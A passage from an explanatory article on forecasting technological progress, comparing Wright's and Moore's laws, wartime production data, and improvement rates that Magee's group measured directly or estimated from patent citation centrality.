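| Milk (US) | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

The match is looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew erratically.

Since k = wg, the gap between fast and slow technologies can also be split into a difference in g, the growth rate of cumulative production, and a difference in the exponent w. Transistor costs fell about four times as fast as solar module costs, with cumulative production growing 1.8 times as fast and w 2.2 times as large. Rapid growth in production is not enough to make costs fall quickly. Danish wind turbines had a slightly higher g than solar modules, but their costs fell less than a third as fast.

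A large Wright exponent, such as milk's, is not evidence of fast learning. Milk's 83% fall per doubling results from dividing an ordinary rate of improvement by a tiny rate of growth. At g = 0.007, a doubling takes about a century. The exponent also depends on a guess about earlier production. Records rarely start with the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier production had grown at the same rate as later production. For a slow-growing product, this adds a large amount of unrecorded experience, which lowers g and raises w.

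Cumulative production fluctuates much less than yearly production because each year's output is usually a small addition to a large total. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if the yearly growth of production has an average of g and a variance of s², the growth of cumulative production has a variance of about s² tanh(g/2). At g = 0.10, the standard deviation of growth is about 22% as large for cumulative production as for yearly production. For primary aluminum, the measured standard deviations were 0.256 for yearly production and 0.040 for cumulative production. An ordinary boom or slump therefore does little to help distinguish the two laws.

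### Forecasts with error bars

To compare the laws more closely, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the same kind of error model that Farmer and Lafond had built for Moore's. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost equals −w times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. If they estimate w from m yearly changes and forecast τ years ahead, then

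expected squared error = σ² [τ + (τ²/m) × G²/(g² + v²)],

where g and v are the mean and standard deviation of past growth in cumulative production, and G is its mean future growth. With perfectly steady growth, v is zero and G equals g, and the expression reduces to the simple formula for Moore's law, σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The expected error is smaller when past production was erratic, because the variation makes it easier to see how cost responds. The error is larger when production is forecast to grow faster, so Wright's law is least precise when policymakers most want to use it, which is when they plan to speed up production. If a government plans to double the growth rate of production, the second term quadruples. For a ten-year forecast based on ten yearly changes, that raises the standard deviation of the error by 58%.

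In hindcasts based on five yearly changes, the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though its forecasts again used the actual later production. For solar modules, the two central forecasts were almost identical, with costs falling at 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that Stephan Alberth had earlier found the experience curve far better than a time trend. Alberth scored forecasts by the number of doublings ahead instead of the number of years.

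Moore's law and Wright's law produce such similar errors that agreement between them gives little extra reason to trust a forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgment with models based on both laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall for six energy technologies.

### When production changes pace

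The two laws make different predictions when production growth changes sharply. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sudden acceleration in solar production, which would make costs fall faster under Wright's law but have no effect on them under Moore's. Suppose instead that the growth of cumulative solar production fell from 0.318 to 0.10 a year. With w = 0.38, Wright's law predicts that k would fall to 0.038, while Moore's law keeps it at 0.121. After ten years, modules would cost 68% of their starting price under Wright's law and 30% under Moore's.

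Even that gap, a factor of 2.3 between the two predictions, would not settle the question, because random shocks like those in solar prices have a standard deviation of a factor of 1.6 over ten years, before any error in the estimated trend. A convincing test would need many technologies whose production changed pace, and the Santa Fe database did not contain them.

Solar power will eventually provide one such case. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They consider this difference small compared with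 the uncertainty of either forecast and regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the choice of law has little effect for wind power. A bigger problem is treating a wind farm as a single technology with a single k. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen on average in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and k declines. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who extended the past rate for the whole farm would miss this floor with either law.

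### Nordhaus's objection

Wright's law is popular in climate policy because it seems to show what subsidies can achieve. The economist William Nordhaus argued that the usual data cannot support this use. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he warns that building learning curves into economic models raises major problems that few people appreciate. One problem is that causation also runs the other way, since people buy more when prices fall.

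Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the argument as a small model. Let a be the rate at which cost would fall without any learning from production, and b the true effect of experience. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it rises by ε percent for each 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and production grows exponentially, then

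k = a + bg,

g = d + εk.

Solving the two equations and dividing k by g gives the exponent that a researcher would measure:

w = (a + bd)/(d + εa).

Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Let outside progress lower the cost at a = 0.05, let demand grow at d = 0.10, and let ε = 1. Then k = 0.05, g = 0.15 and w = 1/3. The researcher still finds that cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of production, the figure the aircraft industry used as its standard, even though none of the fall comes from experience.

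In peacetime data, a regression that includes both time and experience usually can't separate their effects, because the two variables move almost together. The Nordhaus formula failed in the hindcasts for the same reason. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, adding a time trend to the series in Nordhaus's study often changes the estimated effect of experience by more than a factor of ten.

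### American production in the Second World War

A better test of the two laws needs a period when production changed for reasons other than price and did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production later slowed.

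Ford's M-20 armored car shows the advantage of these data. Monthly output rose from the first cars in May 1943 to a peak of 400 in September, then dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor needed per car fell throughout. This counts against explanations based only on economies of scale, which would predict higher costs when output dropped.

The researchers assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit for aircraft, ships and motor vehicles. The second gives the cost of 523 military products, once early and once late in the war. The third has ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. In each dataset, they estimated how cost responded to cumulative production, first without a time trend and then with one.

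| Data | Fall per doubling, no time trend | Fall per doubling, with time trend | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also calls the two contributions "roughly similar".

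These figures also show how much Nordhaus's objection matters. In both sets of data on costs and prices, leaving out the time trend makes the exponent for experience almost 80% too large. The error could be larger in peacetime, when low prices also stimulate demand.

The evidence is strongest for labor hours, where the result barely changes under alternative statistical methods, and much weaker for contract prices. When the researchers let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend in the price data, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. The split between time and experience also depends on the researchers' estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war. Under plausible alternative estimates, the share due to time rises to at most about 70%.

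Individual cases can differ from the average. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber and found that productivity stopped growing when the factory cut production, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer do not find this pattern across their data. They also note that wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, so the results may not carry over to technologies that improve through successive designs.

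If an even split applied to solar modules, k would equal about 0.06 + 0.19g. Halving g, the growth of cumulative production, from 0.318 to 0.159 would reduce k from 0.12 to 0.09. Under Wright's law alone, k would fall to 0.06, and under Moore's law it would stay at 0.12. By the same reasoning, a subsidy that speeds up production would speed up cost reduction by about half as much as a simple experience curve suggests.

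"Experience" in such a regression also stands in for research, larger factories and investment in machinery, and the wartime data cannot separate their effects. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, criticizes the standard experience curve for using deployment as a proxy for all of them. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, separated learning from scale in power generation and found that economies of scale account for a substantial part of the cost decline in several technologies. A curve fitted to ever larger plants may therefore overstate the savings from building many small ones.

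### Breaks in experience curves

In peacetime, a weaker version of the same test is possible as a technology matures, because its production usually grows by a smaller percentage each year. Under Wright's law, w stays constant and k falls, whereas under Moore's law, k stays constant and w, which equals k/g, rises.

In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues looked for such changes across the growth phases of many technologies, both globally and nationally. When a technology moved from its early phase to accelerating growth, the fall in cost per doubling became larger in 35 of 49 series, and the yearly rate of cost reduction rose in 25 of 51, about half. Both results are closer to what Moore's law predicts. At the later move from accelerating to steady growth, the yearly rate rose in only 6 of 19 series. That is closer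 to Wright's law, although a split this uneven could easily occur by chance in so few series. Neither law with fixed parameters describes the whole life of a technology well.

Changes of slope also complicate claims about policy. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* (2015), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the curve bent downward in five of eight energy-related technologies, including compact fluorescent lamps and installed solar systems, meaning that each doubling began to cut costs by more than before. The study links the bends at least partly to government programs that promoted these technologies. However, a curve also bends downward if cost keeps falling at a constant yearly rate while production growth slows, so crediting the programs requires showing that k rose.

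### Improvement without exponential growth in effort

Production is only one measure of the effort put into a technology. Magee and colleagues tested another, the number of patents, in 28 technology domains. When they plotted log performance against time, a straight line fitted well in all 28, with an R² above 0.7. When they replaced time with patents, as Wright's law would suggest if patents measured effort, the R² was below 0.5 in nine domains.

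Domains where patenting did not grow exponentially help to separate the effect of time from that of effort. Magee and colleagues found that performance in these domains still improved exponentially, though Sahal's identity gave poor estimates. If performance depended on a domain's own patents through a fixed power law, the improvement rate k should have changed when the growth of patenting changed.

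This is evidence against a simple causal link between effort within a domain and improvement there, but it does not show that improvement would continue if everyone stopped working. Patents are a crude measure of effort, since companies differ in how readily they file them and a minor patent counts as much as a major one. A domain can also benefit from work done in other industries, such as better materials or faster computers. A steady k could then reflect the growth of science and technology as a whole, which would be smoother than the growth of patenting in any one field.

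Some technologies also improve significantly with hardly any production experience, according to work by Jeffrey Funk and Magee that Lafond and colleagues cite. Wright's law cannot explain these gains. A forecaster who has only laboratory results can still measure k against time, but has no production record from which to estimate w.

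## Thirty technologies measured by Magee and colleagues

Measuring performance against time requires no production records, so it works for technologies that the Santa Fe database could not include. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied the method to technologies as different as medical scanners and aircraft. He began in 2003, according to MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change*, after noticing that many technologies were advancing more slowly than Moore's law. His group's results are a second test of whether technologies divide into a fast group and a slow one.

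### From broad functions to domains

Magee and his colleague Heebyung Koh first measured broad functions, such as storing energy, regardless of which device performed them. After studying information technology in 2006, they compared it with energy in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008), using the same three operations for both: storage, transport and transformation. Most of their metrics divide what a technology delivers by a quantity such as its weight, volume or cost. They kept only the best value for each period and followed most metrics for a century or more, during which the leading device changed several times.

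The information metrics improved by 19% to 37% a year and the energy metrics by 3% to 13%. The gap lasted the whole period, which counts against the popular explanation that energy technologies are older and therefore closer to their limits. Only one of the 14 metrics, engine power per dollar, had nearly stopped rising. It grew very little in the last 60 years of the data, possibly because manufacturers also had to improve fuel economy, noise and emissions. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, which reprints the energy charts, also notes some plateaus but finds no slowdown from the 1970s.

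Grouping technologies by broad function worked less well for energy than for information. Energy stored per kilogram rose by 2.8% a year in batteries, 11.1% in flywheels and 14.8% in capacitors, so no single rate describes energy storage. Magee's group therefore switched to technology domains, which separate devices that do the same job but are based on different bodies of knowledge. By 2014 the group had measured 28 domains. Subarna Basnet then added permanent magnets, and a team that included Magee added hybrid corn. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains all 30 rates and the underlying data.

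### The thirty rates

For each domain, the researchers chose a metric that reflects what buyers want, collected past values from journals, trade magazines and industry reports, and fitted the trend line only to the record-breaking values. Where a series was long enough, they used only the points after 1976, to match the period of their patent data. The years and numbers of points below describe each whole series, so they often fitted the line to fewer points than listed.

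| Technology | Performance metric | Years (data points) | k (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | | | |
| Optical telecommunication | Data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 (13) | 0.651 |
| Wireless telecommunication | Data rate | 1970–2009 (15) | 0.504 |
| Semiconductor memory | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 (20) | 0.432 |
| Integrated circuits (processors) | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 (12) | 0.363 |
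| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 1943–2007 (19) | 0.330 |
| Magnetic storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | 1970–2003 (23) | 0.319 |
| Optical storage | Megabits per cubic centimeter | 1981–2004 (15) | 0.271 |
| Electrical telecommunication | Data rate per dollar | 1858–1983 (10) | 0.143 |
| **Imaging and sequencing** | | | |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Resolution × speed, per dollar | 1980–2006 (6) | 0.475 |
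| Computed tomography (CT) | Resolution × speed | 1971–2006 (13) | 0.367 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 (7) | 0.293 |
| Cameras | Sensitivity | 1987–2008 (11) | 0.156 |
| **Energy** | | | |
| Power transmission | Power × distance | 1889–1983 (10) | 0.149 |
| Capacitors | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2005 (9) | 0.146 |
| Fuel cells | Kilowatts per dollar | 1970–1996 (5) | 0.144 |
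| Solar modules | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 (35) | 0.095 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 1970–2011 (8) | 0.092 |
| Flywheels | Energy per kilogram | 1975–2003 (7) | 0.090 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 (13) | 0.070 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 (24) | 0.057 |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 (11) | 0.031 |
| **Lighting** | | | |
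| LEDs | Light per lamp | 1972–2009 (15) | 0.362 |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per dollar | 1883–1990 (9) | 0.045 |
| **Transport** | | | |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 (12) | 0.122 |
| **Manufacturing, materials and farming** | | | |
| 3D printing | Speed × build volume, divided by layer thickness × machine size × cost | 1991–2006 (5) | 0.376 |
| Photolithography (chip patterning) | Area per hour, divided by size of error | 1962–1986 (11) | 0.240 |
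| Superconductors | Critical temperature | 1970–1995 (7) | 0.095 |
| Permanent magnets | Energy per volume | 1917–2008 (18) | 0.048 |
| Milling machines | Power divided by size of error | 1939–2012 (6) | 0.034 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 (20) | 0.012 |

At the fastest rate performance doubles in just over a year, and at the slowest in 58 years. The median is about 0.15.

A technology with a high k can still be behind its rivals. Capacitors improved about twice as fast as batteries, but around 2005 the best capacitors still held about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram. At the rates in the table, they would need about 60 years to catch up.

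The straight lines fit well, with R² between 0.73 and 0.99, but Magee and colleagues caution that even the best fits are not perfectly exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six long series, five dating back to the nineteenth century, and rejects a constant rate in all of them. The data are consistent with shrinking doubling times.

k therefore depends on the years chosen. Information stored per unit of volume rose by 20.8% a year between 1880 and 2004 in Koh and Magee's data, but magnetic storage has a k of 0.319 in a series that starts in 1970. Batteries improved by 2.8% a year from 1884 and have a k of 0.070 in the later series. The table mostly covers the last quarter of the twentieth century, which was a fast period for both.

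### Two groups or a continuum

In the Santa Fe data, no improving technology has a k between 0.12 and 0.36. Eleven of Magee's 30 domains fall in that range, including aircraft, fuel cells, cameras, optical storage and electronic computation. MRI, 3D printing, CT and LEDs, all outside computing, improve at least as fast as integrated circuits.

The widest remaining gap in the middle of the list, 0.084 between cameras (0.156) and photolithography (0.240), is weak evidence for two separate classes because it is about as large as the likely error in a single rate. Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory could explain only 80% to 84% of the variation in measured rates, because the rest is measurement error. The rates have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the remaining 16% to 20% corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 in k. Their estimate rests on subjective judgments about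 each series.

The empty range in the Santa Fe data probably reflects which series people had collected. Most of those series are chemicals and metals, whereas Magee's group measured many instruments and electronic devices but no bulk chemicals. Neither collection is a random sample. The measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, and Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine.

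Magee's collection may also contain too many fast-improving technologies. Benson and Magee suspect that inventors pursue a new technology mainly when it improves faster than what already exists, and that slower ones disappear before anyone studies them. MRI, CT and 3D printing all became products after 1970, so they went through this selection recently. A forecaster who uses such successes as the reference class for an untried technology will overestimate how fast it will improve.

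Information technology still improved faster on average, with a median k of 0.35 across its eight domains, compared with 0.09 across the nine energy domains. But the two ranges overlap, since electrical telecommunication improved more slowly than capacitors or power transmission. The material a device is made of is also a poor guide to its rate of improvement. LEDs and solar modules are both semiconductor devices, but k is almost four times as high for LEDs.

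If the rates form a continuum, a forecaster who is unsure where a technology belongs should consider intermediate rates as well as a slow case and a fast one. For example, at k = 0.20, a rate that would seem implausible based on the Santa Fe data, a hundredfold improvement takes 23 years.

### Why rates might vary by degrees

Koh and Magee attribute the slow progress of energy technology partly to physics. Every energy conversion loses some energy, whereas a message can in principle be sent without loss. The efficiency of steam power rose from less than 1% in 1700 to about 40% in 2000. Since efficiency cannot exceed 100%, it can improve by at most another factor of 2.5.

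They also draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of chips with machines that carry power. Chip designers can isolate components electrically, so they can improve one without disturbing the rest. In machines that carry power, changing one part forces changes in others, because the parts must match each other to transfer energy efficiently and high power brings side effects such as waste heat.

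Basnet and Magee turned this idea into a formula. In simplified form,

k = A × K / d.

Here K is the rate at which usable technical ideas accumulate across all of science and engineering, and it is the same for every domain. (It is unrelated to the volatility K of the Santa Fe data.) Changing one component affects d components on average, counting the component itself. The parameter A measures how strongly performance responds when designers change a dimension such as size. If the average change affects four components instead of two, k is half as high. Since d is an average and can take many values, the formula predicts a spread of rates instead of two classes.

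In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee tested the part of the formula that concerns d. They read 60 patents to find words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that signal a conflict between components. One patent describes sealing a capacitor to prevent its liquid from leaking onto neighboring parts. They narrowed their list to six words and counted them in the patents of 27 domains. Domains with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between k and the inverse of the count.

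That correlation supports the idea that interactions slow improvement, but it accounts for only about 31% of the variation in k. The word count is also a crude measure, because the same words can describe other things. In a patent on CT scanning, for example, "problem" referred to slow scans, not to a conflict between parts.

### Metrics that combine several qualities

A handful of physical devices improve about as fast as chips, which is the strongest evidence that the fast group is not purely digital. However, most of these devices have metrics that multiply several qualities together, so the k of each metric is the sum of the rates of its parts. The 3D printing metric combines speed, build volume, layer thickness, machine size and cost. If all five improved at the same rate, each would have a k of only 0.075, about the same as batteries. The same division gives 0.16 for each of the three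 qualities in the MRI metric and 0.18 for each of the two in the CT metric.

A combined metric is reasonable for comparing one scanner with another, because buyers care about several qualities at once. But a 3D printer with twice the score may not be worth twice as much, and the k for 3D printing is not comparable with a rate for watts per dollar.

The metric for LEDs, light per lamp, is simpler but ignores electricity use and price. It can rise because lamps get larger or use more power. The k of 0.045 for incandescent lamps is based on light per dollar, so comparing the two rates does not show how quickly LEDs gained on incandescent lamps in value for money.

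These problems weaken the claim that physical devices improve as fast as chips more than they weaken the case for a continuum. Fuel cells, capacitors, genome sequencing and both kinds of data storage all have simple metrics and fall between the two Santa Fe groups.

The choice among simple metrics can also change a technology's place in the list. In Koh and Magee's data, the power that a transmission line carries multiplied by its length rose by 13.2% a year, close to the k of 0.149 in the table. Per dollar of construction cost, it rose by only 4.3% a year, because longer lines at higher voltages cost more to build. That rate would put power transmission with engines and batteries. Koh and Magee call their cost estimates unreliable but believe that the slower growth is real.

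Wireless communication is an even clearer case. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that data rates grew at k = 0.05 from 1895 to 1979 and at k = 0.51 afterwards, when engineers began dividing networks into small cells. The amount of data per unit of radio spectrum grew at about 0.15 throughout. After 1979, the improvement rate relevant to a customer waiting for a download was therefore more than three times the rate relevant to an operator short of spectrum.

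Based on 73 metrics in 28 domains, Basnet and Magee write that improvement rates vary widely between domains but not between metrics for the same domain. In at least two domains, power transmission and wireless, rates do vary widely between metrics.

### Few points, and only records

Some rates are based on very little data. Christopher Benson, who measured many of the domains with Magee, told MIT News that 3D printing was improving at the same rate as semiconductors despite having only a few hundred patents. The 3D printing series has only five data points. If the fit used all five and they scatter randomly around the line, the 95% confidence interval for k is 0.17 to 0.58. On the same assumptions, the interval for integrated circuits, which have 12 points, is 0.32 to 0.41. Fuel cells also have five points, while MRI and milling machines have six each.

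The group's estimates for the same metric can differ. In his 2014 thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson estimates that battery energy per kilogram grows about 3.4% a year. The rate in the 2020 data is 0.070, or about 7% a year, which is about twice as high. Energy per kilogram doubles in about 20 years at the lower rate and about 10 years at the higher one.

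Keeping only record-breaking values can hide a recent halt in progress. Suppose a technology improves at k = 0.10 for 20 years and then stops improving for ten. A line fitted to all the yearly values has a slope of 0.073, but fitting only the records gives 0.10 because the ten flat years contribute no points. The rule does prevent inferior products from distorting the trend, but a forecaster should check the date of the last record before relying on the slope.

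### A comparison with the Santa Fe rates

Solar modules appear in both collections and have almost the same rate, 0.095 in Magee's data and 0.10 in Farmer and Lafond's, even though the two groups calculated k differently. The measurements are not independent, however, because both series cover much of the same price history.

The estimates for semiconductor memory are also close, at 0.432 for transistors per chip and 0.45 for the cost of DRAM. Other pairs differ by a factor of about two or three. Wind turbines have a k of 0.092 in Magee's data, compared with 0.04 for Danish turbines in the Santa Fe data. The k for magnetic storage per unit of volume is 0.319, while the k for hard disk storage per dollar is 0.58. Genome sequencing has a k of 0.293 in a series that ends in 2004, compared with 0.84 in Farmer and Lafond's more recent one.

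Disks and sequencing are in the fast group in the Santa Fe data but in the middle range in Magee's. Where a technology falls relative to the supposed gap therefore depends partly on the metric and the years covered.

### Aircraft after 1975

Passenger aircraft are the only transport domain among the 30, and their series stops in 1975. At k = 0.122, passengers multiplied by speed rose about 400-fold over the series' 49 years. The exponential fit has an R² of 0.98, higher than the 0.90 for electronic computation.

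That growth stopped at about the time the data end. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970, carrying roughly 400 passengers at about 560 miles per hour. Concorde began flying passengers in 1976 at more than twice that speed, but it scored lower than the 747 on this metric because it had only about 100 seats. Its operators retired it in 2003 without a supersonic successor. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, flies about as fast as the 747 and carries roughly one and a half times as many people, so k between the two was only about 0.01.

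If the earlier rate had continued from 1970 to 2007, the largest airliner would have scored about 90 times as high as the first 747, which at the same speed would mean carrying around 36,000 passengers. Airlines had no use for a plane that large. Even the A380 proved too large for most routes, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021. Flying faster uses far more fuel, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

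Inflation-adjusted airfares in the United States still fell by roughly half in the three decades after the government deregulated airlines in 1978, which corresponds to a k of about 0.02. Some of that drop came from competition and fuller planes rather than better aircraft.

The fit up to 1975 showed no sign of the coming change, and the fits for the fastest technologies in the table have the same limitation. Benson and Magee wrote in 2015 that many of the rapidly improving domains had kept up their pace for more than 35 years and that none had appreciably slowed. But none of the 13 domains with a k of 0.24 or more has data after 2009, and the series for optical telecommunication, the fastest, ends in 2002.

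## Rates estimated from patents for 1,757 technologies

The 30 measured domains cover only a small part of technology and include no software, so they are a poor guide to a field like AI. Patents cover almost every technology and list dates, classifications and citations in a standard form. To estimate rates for technologies nobody had measured, Magee's group looked for a feature of a domain's patents that predicts how fast the domain improves.

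### Citations in the first three years

Benson and Magee compared ten patent statistics with the measured rates of 28 domains. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.33 that could be due to chance. The share of citations that went to scientific literature did even worse, at 0.20. The best predictor was the average number of citations a patent receives from later patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. Their straight-line fit is roughly

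k = 0.16C − 0.23,

where C is that average. A domain whose patents receive three early citations each should improve at k = 0.25, and one whose patents receive four at k = 0.41. By adding the average publication year of a domain's patents, Benson and Magee could account for 64% of the variation in k.

They believe that advances in science and in other industries are available to every domain, but that domains differ in how well they can turn these advances into better performance. A domain that does this well produces important inventions that others soon build on, which raises both its citations and its k, so they do not believe that citations themselves cause progress.

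The correlation changed little when they repeated the test on random halves of the 28 domains, and it held when they used only the patents available up to 12 years before the end of their data. They write that an experienced user can estimate a rate from patents in under three hours, whereas looking for performance data can take more than 30 hours and may turn up none.

### Centrality in the citation network

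One weakness of citation counts is that patents in some fields cite more than patents in others. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) tested several predictors and found that a patent's position in the whole citation network was the most reliable.

They measure this position by counting chains of citations. A chain runs from an old patent to a newer one that cites it, then to another that cites that one, and so on. A patent's centrality is the number of chains that pass through it. If five chains of earlier patents lead to a patent and four chains of later patents lead from it, its centrality is 5 × 4 = 20. A patent scores highly only if it draws on many earlier inventions and many later ones build on it.

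To remove the effect of citation habits, the researchers shuffle the citations 1,000 times while keeping the number between each pair of fields and years the same. They calculate how many standard deviations each patent's real centrality is above or below its average in the shuffled networks, then rank the patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1. This rank is the patent's normalized centrality, which averages 0.5 across all patents. X is the mean normalized centrality of the patents in a domain.

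### Dividing the patent system into domains

For the measured domains, researchers had selected the patents one technology at a time. Singh and colleagues automated the selection to cover everything else, using the codes that US patents carry from two classification systems. They treat the American system as a guide to what an invention does and the international system as a guide to the knowledge it uses. A pair of classes, one from each system, is a candidate domain if enough patents belong to both.

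The procedure described in the group's patent application, *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), starts with about 5.1 million patents granted between January 1976 and June 2015 and about 284,000 possible pairs of classes. More than half of the pairs have no patents in common. For the rest, the researchers calculate how many patents would fall into both classes by chance. The American class for internal combustion engines has 62,113 patents and the international one has 35,318, so about 430 patents would be in both by chance. The actual number is 20,575, so the pair becomes a domain. Image projectors and electrical switchboards share two patents, fewer than the nine expected by chance, so the researchers discard that pair.

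If a patent falls into several pairs, they assign it to the largest one. They then drop pairs with fewer than 100 patents, which leaves 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents. Technologies too new to have 100 patents are therefore missing, even if they are improving quickly.

### From centrality to an improvement rate

Singh and colleagues used the 30 measured domains to fit a line relating ln k to X, with each patent's centrality measured three years after its grant. Converting the logarithm back to k gives

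k = exp(6.217X − 4.974) × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in ln k. The second factor is necessary because the fitted line predicts the average of ln k, and converting that average directly would understate the average of k. The errors for the 30 domains imply σ ≈ 0.62, so the factor is about 1.21.

For a domain of average centrality, X = 0.5, the first factor is exp(−1.866) = 0.155. Multiplying by 1.21 gives k = 0.19, a doubling time of 3.7 years. For X = 0.9, the first factor is exp(0.621) = 1.86 and k is 2.25, a doubling time of 3.7 months. Increasing X by 0.1 multiplies k by 1.86 whatever the starting value, so a small error in centrality changes the highest estimates by a large absolute amount. Since X can't exceed 1, the formula can't give a k above about 4.2.

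### Most technologies improve slowly

The estimated rates in the published paper range from 2% to 216% a year, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal, and the fastest is "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". The 2020 preprint by Singh and colleagues gave a slightly wider range, from 1.9% to 228.8%. All these percentages are k multiplied by 100.

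In the preprint, the mean rate is 19% a year, but a few very fast domains raise it. More than 60% of the domains improve at less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% at less than 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than integrated circuits, for which the researchers use a rate of 36.5%. The 20 fastest domains are all related to software.

About 100 domains therefore fall between 25% and 36.5%, close to the middle of the range where the Santa Fe data had no technologies. This supports the view that improvement rates form a continuum, with most technologies at the slow end. The evidence is limited, though, because a formula with large errors would make two separate groups look like one continuous spread.

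These shares also count small and large domains equally. According to figures in the patent application, 1,153 of the domains have fewer than 1,000 patents each and together hold less than 8% of all patents, while the 114 largest hold 56%. The share of domains that improve slowly therefore doesn't measure how much inventive activity is in slow fields.

MIT News gives the rate for integrated circuits as 42% in the text of its article, which is close to their actual yearly growth, and as 36.5% in the caption. Only the 36.5% is k and therefore comparable with the estimates. Even that comparison is inexact, because the 36.5% does not come from patents. The patent formula gives about 44% for integrated circuits, and fewer than 201 domains would exceed that.

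### Patents on artificial intelligence

The American patent system has a class for AI, number 706, and the international system has a class, G06N, for computing based on specific models, such as neural networks. Patents assigned to both classes form the most obvious AI domain. In the preprint, Singh and colleagues list individual rates for the 50 largest domains, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest. This domain is in none of the lists, so its estimated rate must be lower than those of the 20 fastest.

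The only listed domain that includes G06N combines it with American class 715, which covers user interfaces and the display of documents. Its estimated rate is 182.3%, or about a sixfold improvement each year. This rate is for interface software that uses AI techniques, not for AI in general.

An estimate for the main AI domain would also be a poor guide to AI today. The patents end in June 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and many cover older approaches that deep learning has since displaced. AI researchers publish much of their work as papers or free software without patenting it, and US law restricts patents on mathematical methods. Direct measurements of training efficiency are a better source for AI software.

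### How well the formula fits the measured domains

The researchers justify applying the formula to unmeasured technologies with a test that Triulzi and Magee describe. They fitted the formula to a random half of the 30 domains and used it to predict the rates of the other half. They repeated this for each year until 2015, using the patents available up to that year. Centrality gave the most accurate predictions, and its results depended least on which domains and years they used for the fit.

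Singh and colleagues also checked that their domains were more than arbitrary collections of patents. Almost any random group of 100 or more patents would have a mean centrality between 0.44 and 0.56. The real domains range from about 0.14 to 0.9, which chance cannot explain. Centrality therefore varies between technologies, but whether it predicts k can be tested only on domains where k has been measured.

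For those domains, Triulzi and Magee list the measured rate next to the patent estimate. They used the earlier version of the formula, which is based on the centrality of the patents a domain cites and fits about as well as the later one.

| Technology | Measured k | Patent estimate | Estimate ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Wireless telecommunication | 0.504 | 0.425 | 0.8 |
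| Integrated circuits | 0.363 | 0.436 | 1.2 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 3.1 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.4 |
| Passenger aircraft | 0.122 | 0.059 | 0.5 |
| Solar modules | 0.095 | 0.161 | 1.7 |
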